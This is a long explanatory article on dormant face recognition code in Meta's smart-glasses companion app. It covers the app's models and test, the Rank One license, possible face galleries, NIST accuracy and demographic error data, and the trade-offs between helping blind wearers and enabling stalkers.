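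According to Buchodi, the app's search index, which finds the most similar stored faceprint, was set up for lists of exactly the length that the SFace model produces. This small detail suggests that Meta's engineers built the parts to work together, and that they weren't left over from unrelated projects.

### What happens after the search

If the search finds a match, the app shows a phone notification with the words "Person recognized". The notification links to another screen, where the wearer would presumably see whom the glasses had recognized. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) describes the link as meant to open the person's profile. Buchodi found that the linked screen was missing from the app.

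If the search finds no match, the app stores the cropped picture of the face and its faceprint in a folder named NameTagsPending. Each of the faceprint's 2,048 numbers takes four bytes, for a total of 8,192 bytes. A thousand strangers' faceprints would take about 8 megabytes, less than a tenth of the space the three models use. The cropped pictures would add to this, but the phone would be unlikely to run out of room.

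When Bosworth described the feature, he did not say what happens to a stranger's faceprint after the search. The code that Buchodi examined could save it in this folder, rather than delete it immediately, along with a picture that any human could recognize.

The folder's name suggests that the app would use these faces later, and The Next Web reported that the app stored them for future processing. The app could compare them again after new people had joined the gallery, or it could show the wearer a picture and ask for a name, which would enroll the stranger. Horne reported that a May version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met", which fits the second use better. It makes sense to want that help after a party, but the software can't easily tell someone the wearer spoke to from someone standing behind them in the picture, and the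 code would save any face it couldn't match.

Meta declined to say how long the app would keep the pictures and faceprints of unrecognized people, or whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers, according to The Next Web. Both answers would matter a lot to bystanders. The name NameTagsPending could describe a folder that the app empties every night or one that grows for years, and the first would be much less intrusive.

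### The test with a portrait of Foucault

Buchodi tested whether the parts worked together by running them on a portrait of Michel Foucault, a French philosopher who died in 1984 and is known for his writing on surveillance.

Buchodi had to set up parts of the test by hand. In the finished feature, the picture would come from the glasses, but Buchodi gave the photograph directly to the app's handler, the code that receives a picture and starts recognition. The database also needed a matching faceprint, and Buchodi had not seen Meta deliver any faceprints. EFF describes how a researcher, evidently Buchodi, added a face by connecting the phone to a computer in debug mode, which lets developers send commands to a phone.

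The app's own code then detected the face, computed the 2,048 numbers, searched the database, found the match and displayed the notification. Buchodi didn't have to write a missing step or substitute another model. This is strong evidence that Meta had a working recognition system on the phone, and that the system mainly lacked a supply of pictures and a gallery.

The test provides very little evidence of how accurate the system was. Finding one face in a database that contains it is about the easiest task for a recognition system, and even an inaccurate system would often succeed. Buchodi's account also doesn't show that the glasses could send pictures to the handler on their own. EFF wrote that once the researcher had added a face, "the glasses would subsequently detect that face when it came into view". This goes further than Buchodi's description, in which the picture was a test photo.

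On the ordinary account, the parts of the feature that a wearer would see never appeared. Meta's servers didn't send any identities to the database, and the profile screen was missing. So Buchodi wrote that the finding was not that "Meta is secretly identifying the people you look at". But the software for doing so was on the phone, and Meta controlled whether it ran.

Some coverage was less careful. EFF called the code "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers", but "dormant", the word in Buchodi's title, is more accurate because Buchodi had to start the code by hand. In a later article, WIRED wrote that the face database on users' phones "was populated by Meta's servers". That may describe what the code was designed to do, but Buchodi did not see this happen.

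Finding no identities on one account is also limited evidence, because software companies often turn on an unfinished feature for their own employees first, and Buchodi's account would have shown no sign of that. According to EFF, Meta refused to say what it had done with any data it might have collected in internal testing.

### Exploration or a nearly finished product

Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels said the findings were "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, Horne reported. Daniels added that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made".

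The case against this description is fairly strong. According to Horne, core parts of the system had been in the app since January, while Meta was publicly saying it was still thinking the idea through. A company that only wants to know whether phones can recognize faces can test this on its employees' phones, without sending 100 megabytes of face recognition models to customers. It also has little need for a friendly name like "Connections" or a line of text about remembering people, which both look like preparation for users. On this reading, Meta had done most of the engineering and was waiting for the right moment to turn the feature on.

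Much of this could also have an innocent explanation. Companies that update their apps every week or two routinely include unfinished features and keep them switched off, because maintaining one version of an app is easier than maintaining several. They later abandon many of these features. The missing profile screen suggests that this one wasn't ready, and wearers would probably have needed at least one more update to use it properly.

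The number of people affected is also unclear. The app had more than 50 million downloads, but some people delete an app after downloading it, and others may have kept an old version, so the code may have been on fewer than the 50 million phones that some outlets reported. Buchodi's test shows that the models reached an ordinary account, which makes it likely that they reached many others, but it doesn't show how many.

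Daniels's statement is true in that no consumer could use the feature, but it is misleading because Meta had sent the software to consumers' phones. "Exploring" can also describe anything from an early discussion to a product that needs only a launch date, and the code was much closer to a finished product. Meta had built a prototype that could recognize a face, alert the wearer and save the faces of strangers. None of this shows that its executives had decided to release it, and Meta removed nearly all of the code the day after the reports appeared. Bosworth called WIRED's coverage "incredibly misleading", but Gizmodo noted that he did not specify what was wrong with it.

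### The license from Rank One

The app also contained traces of a second face recognition system. Meta had licensed software from Rank One Computing (ROC), which sells face recognition mainly to governments. WIRED found the evidence in the companion app's face recognition code, according to Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project*, which summarizes WIRED's investigation. The reporters also found a leaked copy of the license, which was still valid, according to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*.

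Rank One, founded in Denver in 2015, gets about 80 percent of its revenue from government customers. The US Marshals Service uses its software to confirm prisoners' identities without taking fingerprints. Rank One also researched long-range face recognition for US Special Operations Command, at distances of up to a kilometer by the company's own account. Recognizing a face from that far away requires a powerful lens, so licensing the software wouldn't be enough to let the glasses do it.

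The Next Web's article begins by saying that Meta's system "was built on" Rank One's software, which is probably too strong. It later says that the licensed software sat dormant in the app alongside Meta's own system and that Meta never switched it on for users. Buchodi's test also ran from detection to notification on the three models described above. Meta may have wanted a commercial system as a benchmark or a backup for its own. Meta declined to say why it had bought the license, when the relationship began or whether it continues, and Rank One declined to comment.

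The license covered two functions, face recognition and liveness detection. Liveness detection checks whether a camera is pointed at a real person or an imitation, such as a photograph or mask. Its most familiar use is to stop a thief from unlocking someone's phone or bank account with a picture of the owner. In glasses, it could prevent false alerts, such as one saying that a politician is nearby when the wearer has only walked past a poster. It could also prevent a wearer from using the glasses to identify a stranger in a photograph.

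In the Foucault test, the app accepted a flat portrait of a man who had been dead for more than forty years and reported that it had recognized a person. At least the part of Meta's process that Buchodi ran evidently had no liveness check. The finished feature could still have included one at an earlier stage, before the glasses' picture reached the handler, and Buchodi's test would have bypassed it.

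The license allowed up to 10 million templates, or faceprints, which is weak evidence of a plan to recognize strangers. Nobody knows 10 million people, but software companies often sell licenses in standard sizes, and a customer may use only a small fraction of what it buys. At 8,192 bytes each, the size of Meta's own faceprints, 10 million templates would also take up about 82 gigabytes, more than many people have free on their phones. Rank One's templates may be much smaller, in which case a phone could hold that many. A server could hold them easily at either size.

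## Whose faces could be recognized

The same face recognition software can be a memory aid or a tool for identifying strangers, depending on whose faces are in its gallery. Buchodi published the layout of the gallery in Meta's companion app, which consists mainly of a table of named people and a table of faces, each linked to a person. When the app finds a similar enough faceprint, it looks up the person and puts their name in the notification. It would follow the same steps for the wearer's cousin as for a stranger who once posted a photo on Instagram.

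Neither table has a column labeled for how a faceprint was added or whether the person consented, though both have a general-purpose column that could hold such details. The layout therefore doesn't show whom Meta meant to include.

### Five possible galleries

The Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted describes two options, recognizing the wearer's connections and recognizing people with public accounts. Meta could also limit recognition to people each wearer adds, which is close to what Bosworth described in July, or to people who sign up to be recognized. The numbers below are rough estimates.

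| Who is in the gallery | Likely source of the faceprints | Who agreed | Number of people | What a wearer could learn about a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People the wearer enrolls | The wearer's own pictures | The wearer, and the other person only if Meta requires it | Dozens to hundreds | Nothing |
| People who opt in | Pictures they provide or approve | Everyone in the gallery | Thousands to more than a billion | Whatever the stranger chose to share |
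| The wearer's connections | Profile photos and tagged photos | People who accepted a connection, but not face recognition | Usually hundreds | Nothing, if both sides have to accept the connection |
| Anyone with a public account | Public photos on Meta's platforms | People who made their posts public, but did not agree to face recognition | Probably hundreds of millions | Name and public posts |
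| Anyone at all | The open web or official records | Nobody | Billions | Name, and possibly employer, phone number and address |

*Meta Thinks It Can Convince You That Smart Glasses Need Facial Recognition* (Pero, 2026) quotes Bosworth describing a gallery that would include "somebody that you met in person with your glasses on who introduced themselves". Before Facebook released its first glasses in 2021, he had already told Bloomberg that face recognition could remind people of the names of those they had met, according to *ID by Eyeglasses*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

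Requiring an introduction would limit wearers to names that people had given them. But someone who introduces herself at a party probably isn't thinking about whether a phone should store her faceprint. The rule would also be hard to enforce. If the wearer types in the name, the software can't easily check whether the person gave it or the wearer read it off her conference badge.

A personal gallery might also have to hold more than names. Veterans with brain injuries want to know "what's my history with this person?", as Bosworth put it in the interview Hutchinson reported. To answer, the app would need some record of earlier meetings, such as dates, places or what the two people talked about. Such a record could greatly help someone with memory loss, but it would give the other person more reason to want a say in it.

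Bosworth also said that the app would encrypt the faces on the wearer's device. But Buchodi found that the June code stored pictures and faceprints of the faces it failed to match in unencrypted files, in a folder that other apps can't normally open. Meta could easily add encryption before a release. This would help if someone stole the phone, but it wouldn't limit what the wearer could do with the faces.

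An opt-in gallery has the clearest consent, and it can still be enormous if a company with as many users as Meta asks all of them. When Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021, it said that more than a third of its daily users had opted in to face recognition and that it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. How many users agree, and how well they understand what they are agreeing to, depends on whether they see a clear explanation or just a button they press to get back to their messages.

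People who opt in also need a way to opt out later. If thousands of phones have copies of a person's faceprint, Meta has to get it removed from all of them. Both of the app's tables have a column marked "deleted", which apps commonly use to tell other devices to drop an entry. A connection to Meta's servers could therefore help remove people from the gallery as well as add them.

An opt-in gallery could disappoint a blind wearer. If one person in ten had joined, the glasses would name about two people in a room of twenty, and the wearer's sister might not be one of them. A gallery of the wearer's connections would probably include more of the people the wearer wants to recognize, although it would miss relatives who don't use Meta's platforms.

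The connections option could be more or less intrusive, depending on what counts as a connection. On Facebook, people become friends only when one accepts the other's request. On Instagram, anyone can follow a public account without asking. If following were enough, a wearer could follow hundreds of students at a university and then recognize them on campus without having met any of them. The Times refers to people "a user knows", which suggests that Meta had something narrower in mind, but the software would still need a rule for deciding whom a user knows.

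The public-account option would cover far more people. Meta said in 2025 that Instagram had 3 billion monthly users. If a fifth of them had a public account with a clear picture of their face, the gallery would include 600 million people. Many of those users chose to let strangers see their posts, but a stranger normally has to know someone's name or username to find their account. With this gallery, the stranger would only need to see the person's face.

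Kaspersky recommends making Meta accounts private but warns that this may not prevent recognition, partly because a friend with a public account can still post pictures of someone whose account is private. Kaspersky also writes that the wider version might draw on WhatsApp and Messenger, which goes further than the Times's report.

For someone with a public account, this option would be very similar to a universal lookup tool. The two people who told the Times that Meta wasn't planning such a tool may have been right, since the feature would return nothing for people without an account. But a man on a train could still use it to learn the name of a woman who has a public account for her pottery business.

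Some people object even to a narrow gallery. In a poll on the page of Horne's article, 14 percent of readers accepted face recognition in smart glasses outright, another 14 percent accepted it only for people the wearer knew, and 68 percent rejected it. Only 69 people had voted, and people who read about Meta's hidden code on an Android news site aren't typical of the public.

### "Not building a central face database"

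Meta has described its plans mostly by saying what it isn't making. TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses* quotes a 5 June email from Daniels, the Meta spokesperson, to the news site SFGATE. He called the reports about the app "sensational" and said Meta was not "building a central face database".

"Central face database" most naturally means a single collection on Meta's servers that every pair of glasses can search. If Meta never builds one, it can't offer the simplest version of the public-account option, in which a phone sends a stranger's faceprint to Meta and gets a name back, so the statement is meaningful. But it only describes what Meta was doing in June and doesn't promise anything about the future. It also doesn't rule out many smaller databases on wearers' phones, regardless of who fills them.

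Buchodi found that the app kept its gallery in RLDrive, Meta's system for syncing data between devices, in a section that appeared designed for Meta to fill remotely. Meta could use this simply to copy a wearer's personal gallery of friends to a new phone, but it could also use it to deliver faceprints it had computed from Instagram photos. Buchodi saw no faceprints arrive, so the test can't show which use Meta intended.

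Meta's statement is therefore compatible with the app's design. For example, if a wearer had 500 connections, Meta's servers could compute faceprints from their profile photos, send them to the wearer's phone and then delete the server copies. There would be no central database, but Meta would still have measured the faces of 500 people who might know nothing about it. If the wearer's phone computed the faceprints instead, Meta might never have them.

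It also matters whether Meta keeps copies of the faceprints. If the owners of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 each had a gallery of 500 people, they would have 3.5 billion faceprints in total, with many people appearing more than once. Each wearer could search only 500, but if Meta kept readable copies on its servers for syncing, a hacker or a government could look for all the named faces in one place. End-to-end encryption would prevent this by letting Meta store the copies without being able to read them. Bosworth's remark about encrypting faces on the device doesn't cover copies elsewhere.

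### How many faces fit on a phone

At 8,192 bytes per faceprint, a gallery of 500 contacts would need about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of one photo. A gallery of the 10 million people in the Rank One license would need about 82 gigabytes.

If the phone can read 2 gigabytes a second from storage, checking every faceprint in the 82-gigabyte gallery would take about 41 seconds, and the stranger might have left by then. Searching the 500 contacts would take a few thousandths of a second.

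Compression changes these figures a lot. The app uses four bytes per number, which is more precision than a comparison usually needs. Rounding each number to one of 256 values would cut it to one byte. Keeping only whether each number is positive or negative would cut it to one bit, an eighth of a byte.

| Gallery | People | As stored in the app | One byte per number | One bit per number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
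| Contacts | 500 | 4 MB | 1 MB | 0.1 MB |
| The most friends Facebook allows | 5,000 | 41 MB | 10 MB | 1.3 MB |
| Friends of 500 friends, if none overlap | 250,000 | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 64 MB |
| Rank One license | 10 million | 82 GB | 20 GB | 2.6 GB |
| A very large public gallery | 1 billion | 8.2 TB | 2 TB | 256 GB |

Plus and minus signs are enough to recognize a face because there are 2,048 of them. If faceprints behaved like arrows in random directions, two faceprints θ degrees apart would differ in about θ/180 of their signs. Those of two unrelated people would be about 90 degrees apart and differ in about 50 percent of their signs. Two photographs of one person with a cosine similarity of 0.59, as in the earlier example, are about 54 degrees apart and would differ in about 30 percent. With 2,048 signs, chance would rarely move the figure for unrelated people by more than 3 percentage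 points, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

Real faceprints are less regular, and compressing them this much would cause more mistakes, especially between people who look alike. A common remedy is to use the signs to shortlist perhaps a hundred candidates and then compare their full faceprints. The phone could download those hundred faceprints from a server, which would take less than a megabyte of data.

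The storage calculation therefore fits Meta's account of a small gallery on the phone, but such a gallery could still include people the wearer doesn't know. A promise that face recognition "runs on your phone" is mainly about where the matching happens. The friends of a wearer's friends are mostly strangers, and 250,000 of their faces would fit in 2 gigabytes without any compression. Meta could also send each phone only the faces of people its owner was likely to meet, which would take about 330 megabytes for a university with 40,000 students.

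If Meta ran the search on its servers, the size of the gallery would hardly matter. The phone would send one faceprint of 8,192 bytes, far smaller than a photo, and receive a name. A billion uncompressed faceprints would fit on a single large hard drive. Meta would receive the faceprint of everyone the wearer tried to identify, including people who weren't in the gallery. The code that Buchodi tested searched on the phone instead.

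### Products that already recognize faces

Blind people have been able to use small personal galleries of faces for years. Microsoft's Seeing AI, a phone app that describes the user's surroundings aloud, lets the user photograph a friend and save their name, then announces the friend when they appear on camera. Envision's smart glasses for blind people work similarly. OrCam, an Israeli company, has sold a small camera that attaches to ordinary glasses and can also learn the faces of people the user knows.

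These products are very close to what Bosworth described, and they are evidence that Meta could give blind wearers much of what they ask for without taking faceprints from Instagram. But they don't have Meta's prices or its millions of customers, and a blind person might reasonably prefer one stylish pair of glasses to a specialized device.

PimEyes, the face search service used in the I-XRAY project, is near the other end of the scale. It doesn't supply names, but the web pages it finds often do, for example when a picture comes from an employer's staff list. The people in the results did not enroll, and many have probably never heard of PimEyes.

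PimEyes says it doesn't search social networks, so Meta could build a gallery of faces that PimEyes lacks, many already linked to a name and a personal page. With the public-account option, Name Tag could work better than PimEyes for someone who appears on Instagram but nowhere else online.

### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024, the two Harvard students behind I-XRAY connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to PimEyes, which gave the glasses a very large gallery of faces to match against. The students said in a video that they had identified dozens of people without those people knowing, according to the technology publication 404 Media, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta to Add Facial Recognition to Glasses After All*.

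This is good evidence that the method can work on strangers in public, but it gives little idea of how often it does, because "dozens" could be most of the people the students tried or a small share of them. People who make demonstration videos also tend to show the attempts that worked.

Meta responded at the time by pointing to the recording light, according to the Times. Its spokesperson Dave Arnold also asked 404 Media whether PimEyes "could be used with ANY camera" and suggested that the article should say so. Arnold was right that the students could have used a phone. 404 Media replied that this missed the point, because the students had chosen glasses that look like any other pair, so people wouldn't notice.

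Both sides had a point, but Arnold's argument that Meta's glasses weren't to blame in 2024 depended on another company having supplied the gallery. Meta can't use that defense once it supplies a gallery itself.

### Do competitors already offer this?

Meta has suggested that other companies already offer similar products. In its statement to the Times, it said that "some products already exist in the market". Kaspersky quotes Meta as saying, more strongly, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not", but doesn't say when or to whom Meta said this. Meta did not name a product in either statement.

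Products that recognize faces already exist, including Seeing AI and PimEyes. The claim that competitors offer this type of product is true only if "competitors" includes makers of assistive devices and "this type" means products that recognize faces from a gallery the user fills. PimEyes identifies strangers, but it is a search engine and doesn't compete with Meta's glasses. In 2025, 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well* pointed out that large technology companies, including Meta, had long been able to combine face recognition with a live camera and had chosen not to release it.

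Google, probably Meta's most important new rival in smart glasses, is advertising nearly the opposite. Its first glasses with its Gemini AI assistant go on sale on 10 December 2026. Google's announcement, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026), lists face redaction among their privacy features. The glasses hide faces when the wearer uses the AI, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN article reprinted by KSL. Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026) also mentions limits on what the glasses can do with faces in real time.

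Google's redaction doesn't set it far apart from Meta, which says it already blurs faces in the pictures it uses to answer wearers' questions. Google could also change its policy, and owners of either company's glasses can take an ordinary photo and upload it to PimEyes. Still, Google is promoting glasses that hide faces from its assistant, so it is a poor example of a competitor that already offers a feature like Name Tag. Meta's comparison with competitors works reasonably well for a memory aid, which blind people can already get elsewhere, but not for recognizing strangers from their Instagram accounts.

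## How often the system would name the wrong person

No accuracy figure for Name Tag is public, and Buchodi's test with the portrait of Foucault used only one face. Tests of other face recognition systems give a rough idea of what to expect, and simple arithmetic shows why accuracy would differ so much between a gallery of friends and a gallery of strangers.

### Two kinds of mistake

A false match occurs when the system treats two different people as the same person, and a missed match occurs when it fails to connect two pictures of one person. With Name Tag, a false match would give the wearer a wrong name, while a missed match would usually give no name for someone who is in the gallery.

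The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition software from companies around the world. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* defines rates for both mistakes, counted per search. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anybody at or above the match threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above that threshold.

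Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so operators usually decide how many false positives they can accept and set the threshold to match, according to NIST. A casino with staff to check each alert can accept more false positives than the operator of an automatic door can.

### How the gallery multiplies false names

Suppose the wearer looks at a stranger who isn't in a gallery of *N* people. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that a single comparison between two different people reaches the threshold. The system avoids a false name only if it gets all *N* comparisons right, which has probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The chance of a false name is therefore

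P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

One in a million is a common value for *f*. Apple claims about this rate for unlocking an iPhone with Face ID, as NIST's Patrick Grother noted in the 2026 talk *Face Recognition*. With 500 people in the gallery, P is 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. A wearer who passes 1,000 strangers a day would get about one false name every two days.

As long as *P* is small, it is close to *N* times *f*, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false names. With 5,000 people in the gallery, the same wearer would get about five false names a day. With 250,000, roughly the number of friends of friends in the earlier example, the wearer would get about 220. With 10 million, the number in the Rank One license, *P* is 99.995 percent, and the system would give almost every stranger a false name.

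A stricter threshold can prevent this, but it also makes the system miss more correct matches. In a hypothetical system, pictures of the same person have an average similarity of 0.6, pictures of different people average 0, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Match threshold | Friends the system misses | False match rate (*f*) | Chance of a false name, 500 people | Chance of a false name, 10 million people |
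| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2% | 32 in a million | 1.6% | Almost 100% |
| 0.475 | 11% | 1 in a million | 0.05% | Almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | 1% |

This hypothetical system works well when it searches a few hundred friends. To search 10 million people and rarely name the wrong person, it would have to miss half of the people it should recognize.

The number of strangers the glasses check matters as much as the size of the gallery. A wearer who asks about five strangers a day, with 500 people in the gallery and *f* at one in a million, would get a false name about once every 400 days. Super sensing would check continually, so it would be closer to the case of 1,000 strangers a day.

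### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of error and that the comparisons are independent, but neither is true of real faces. A stranger who resembles one of the wearer's friends may also resemble that friend's brother. If the stranger takes the same train as the wearer, the glasses could make the same mistake every morning, while another wearer with a gallery of the same size gets no false names for weeks.

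Search software can also violate the assumption. Some programs adjust each score according to who else is in the gallery, and others arrange the faceprints in a graph to skip most of the comparisons. NIST found that the false positive rate of some algorithms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST therefore measures identification accuracy directly, by running many searches and counting the mistakes.

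The code in Meta's companion app compared faceprints by cosine similarity, which depends only on the two faces, so the formula is probably a reasonable guide to it. But nobody outside Meta knows what *f* would be.

### What NIST has measured

NIST's largest identification test uses mugshots to search a gallery of 12 million people. Police take mugshots from the front, at close range and in good light. In early 2023, the best algorithm missed 0.12 percent of the people in the gallery at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of the results by Neurotechnology, a competing company. Idemia, a French company, made the best algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

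A false positive rate of 0.3 percent in a gallery of 12 million corresponds, by the formula, to an *f* of about one in four billion. The mistake in the 10-million example is therefore nearly certain only because the threshold is too loose. The best software can use a much stricter threshold and still find almost everybody. But even a rate of 0.3 percent would give a wearer who passes 1,000 strangers a day three false names daily, and that assumes the glasses capture faces as clearly as mugshots do.

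The technology has probably improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in the newest round of the 12-million test. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40 percent since 2025 in a test that compares visa photos with border photos. The company is advertising its own product, but NIST runs the tests.

The best companies' results don't apply to other companies. ROC, whose software Meta licensed, pointed out at a NIST conference in 2025 that error rates among the ten leading algorithms varied much more in identification than in verification. ROC's newest algorithm had the fourth-lowest miss rate in a NIST verification test on mugshots but came 14th in a category with heads turned at least 45 degrees, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. ROC's results are weak evidence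 about Name Tag, since Buchodi's test ran on Meta's own models.

Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for him using pictures from different years. They could find him, as the first result and with a high score, from a 2014 photograph in full profile and from one with a heavy shadow. They still missed him in some poor pictures. A test on one man can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a turned head no longer reliably prevents recognition.

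Old pictures still cause errors, especially pictures of young people. Grother reported results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, with a gallery of 1.6 million people. When the stored picture was ten years old and showed a young teenager, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. If Meta built galleries from profile photos, it would face the same problem with users who haven't changed theirs since school.

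### Differences by sex, age and origin

False matches are much more common for some groups than for others. In tests whose results NIST updated in December 2025, algorithms searched a gallery of about 350,000 adults from four regions. The gallery held medium-quality border-crossing photographs, and the search pictures were high-quality portraits like those in visa applications. NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity.

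It set each algorithm's threshold so that Eastern European women had a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. At that threshold, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40 percent. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than about three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of the larger gap comes from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to match the wrong person. After correcting for this, the gap is still a factor of about 60. West African women made up a smaller group, so the same correction raises NIST's example for them from 19 times higher to about 50 times higher per comparison.

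False match rates also vary with age. NIST set one algorithm to an overall false match rate of 30 in a million. Its rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a gallery held 50 people from the same group as a passing stranger, the formula would give a 0.3 percent chance of a false name for the Polish men and a 50 percent chance for the Nigerian women.

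That situation would be common with smart glasses, because many wearers have friends who resemble the people around them in age and origin. Algorithms are perhaps 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two people from the same group than two people from different groups. A retired woman in Lagos could therefore get far more false names than a student in Warsaw with the same glasses.

NIST attributes these differences mainly to training pictures that include too few people from some groups, so a better camera wouldn't remove them. Missed matches depend more on how the picture is taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* mentions cameras that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. The camera in smart glasses stays at the wearer's eye level, so it will be at the wrong height whenever the other person's face is much higher or lower,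 such as when the other person is a child or the wearer uses a wheelchair.

NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This protects that group but makes the system miss more people in every other group. The gap in false positives between groups varies so much from one algorithm to another that Meta would have to measure it for its own model.

### What glasses would change

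NIST's tests include more than posed portraits, but none of the picture types below closely matches what the glasses would capture on a busy street.

| Condition | What NIST's tests include | What glasses would often capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle | Profile mugshots and heads turned 45 degrees or more | Heads that turn, nod and tilt during a conversation |
| Distance | Close portraits, and video from 300 meters or more | Anything from a face across the table to one a few dozen pixels wide |
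| Motion | Video of people in crowded places such as airports | Moving people, filmed by a camera that moves with the wearer's head |
| Light | Visa photos, border kiosks and outdoor video with light from one side | Dim restaurants, bright windows and streetlights |

The video conditions come from NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), which tests whether algorithms correctly identify or ignore people who aren't posing for the camera. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (2017), NIST's report on an earlier round, found that recognizing such people is much harder than recognizing people in traditional portraits. That round tested algorithms from 2015, so its error rates would be a poor guide to today's software.

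Grother showed that a bad picture can create false matches as well as make the system miss people. When he compared faces from pictures of only 32 by 24 pixels, different people got high similarity scores. False matches also became more common as heads turned further to the side. The face detector in Meta's app shares its name with a design that looks for faces as small as 16 pixels wide, so an app could easily find faces that are too small to identify safely.

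Meta could have the app ignore small or blurred faces and wait for a better picture. ROC argues that when every leading algorithm fails on a poor picture, rejecting it is often the best an operator can do. The wearer would then hear nothing until the other person came closer, a fairly small inconvenience compared with hearing the wrong name.

Measurements on pictures from wearable cameras are scarce. *Challenges and Trends in Egocentric Vision* (2025), a survey of research on such cameras, describes an early face recognition system on Google Glass and researchers who generated artificial pictures because they had too few real ones. *Talk to Me, Not the Slides* (2026) describes a wearable assistant that helps speakers make eye contact with their audience. The assistant identified faces more accurately than the comparison method, but it lost track of a face when the view shifted suddenly, and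 motion blur made the identification model less confident. Recognizing members of an audience is a different task from rejecting thousands of strangers, so Meta's customers couldn't infer from even a high score how often to expect a false name.

### What a wrong name costs

For most wearers, a wrong name would usually be embarrassing. They might greet a client as somebody else and ask about the wrong person's children. Sighted wearers could catch some mistakes, because people are very good at recognizing those they know well. They would notice if the glasses identified a stranger as their sister, but they would be much less likely to notice a mistake about someone they met once at a conference, which is when they would most want help.

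People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, as Grother emphasized. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to catch a system's false matches depends on the algorithm and its security settings. A stricter threshold would give the wearer fewer wrong names, but the remaining errors would tend to involve people who look very alike. Identical twins are the extreme case, and no reasonable threshold reliably separates them.

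The assistant could express doubt, for example by saying "this might be Ana". NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so Meta would have to do this carefully. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean the system has an 80 percent chance of being right, because that chance also depends on the gallery and on how many strangers the wearer meets.

Both kinds of mistake are worse for a blind wearer. If the glasses wrongly announce a friend, the wearer can't check the face and might say something private before hearing the other person's voice. If the glasses miss a friend, the wearer may sit through an event without knowing the friend is there. A threshold that suits sighted wearers, who can manage without a name, could therefore make the glasses miss too many people for blind wearers. Asking "Ana, is that you?" would resolve many of these cases, but it would also bring back some of the awkwardness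 the feature was supposed to remove.

A false match can also harm the person in front of the camera and the person whose name comes up. If the glasses mistake a man outside a clinic for the wearer's colleague, the wearer may believe that the colleague is ill. If they mistake the man for someone who once threatened the wearer, he may face hostility without knowing why.

Businesses and police have already made serious mistakes of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years after finding that its system had produced thousands of false positive matches. Grother's talk includes the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after face recognition misidentified them. Police are supposed to investigate a match before they act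 on it, but someone wearing the glasses would have only a few seconds to check a name before the person in front of them expected a greeting.

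## Who would gain and who could be harmed

Most of the harms that opponents of Name Tag predict would come from the glasses identifying people correctly. A blind woman could learn that her neighbor is across the room and go over to say hello, but a stalker could also learn the name of a woman on his train and may then be able to find out where she lives. Much of the argument is about whether Meta could help blind people without also helping stalkers.

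### What blind people want to know

Blind people can often recognize friends by voice, but only once the friends speak. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) points out that blind people have very few other ways to learn about the people around them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments*, interviewed eight legally blind people about how they find their friends. The participants listened for familiar voices, called out "Who's here?" or phoned. But people can't shout in a library, and it is hard to pick out a voice in a loud restaurant. One woman had agreed to meet her blind husband inside the front door of a mall, but they came in from different sides. Eventually a stranger told her that her husband was standing about ten feet away.

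The interviewees cared more about who was nearby than about where those people were, what they looked like or whether they were smiling. This supports Bosworth's claim that blind people most often ask Meta who is in the room. Eight interviews are not many, and Bosworth has a product to promote. But Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of 365 older people with poor sight, in which recognizing others was one of the most common social difficulties.

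Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes called glasses that recognize faces "so important and powerful for this group of humans", according to the Oman Observer's reprint of the Times article. Mark Riccobono of the National Federation of the Blind would also welcome such glasses. In *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, he told CBS News that the current glasses "work well for some things" but not for others.

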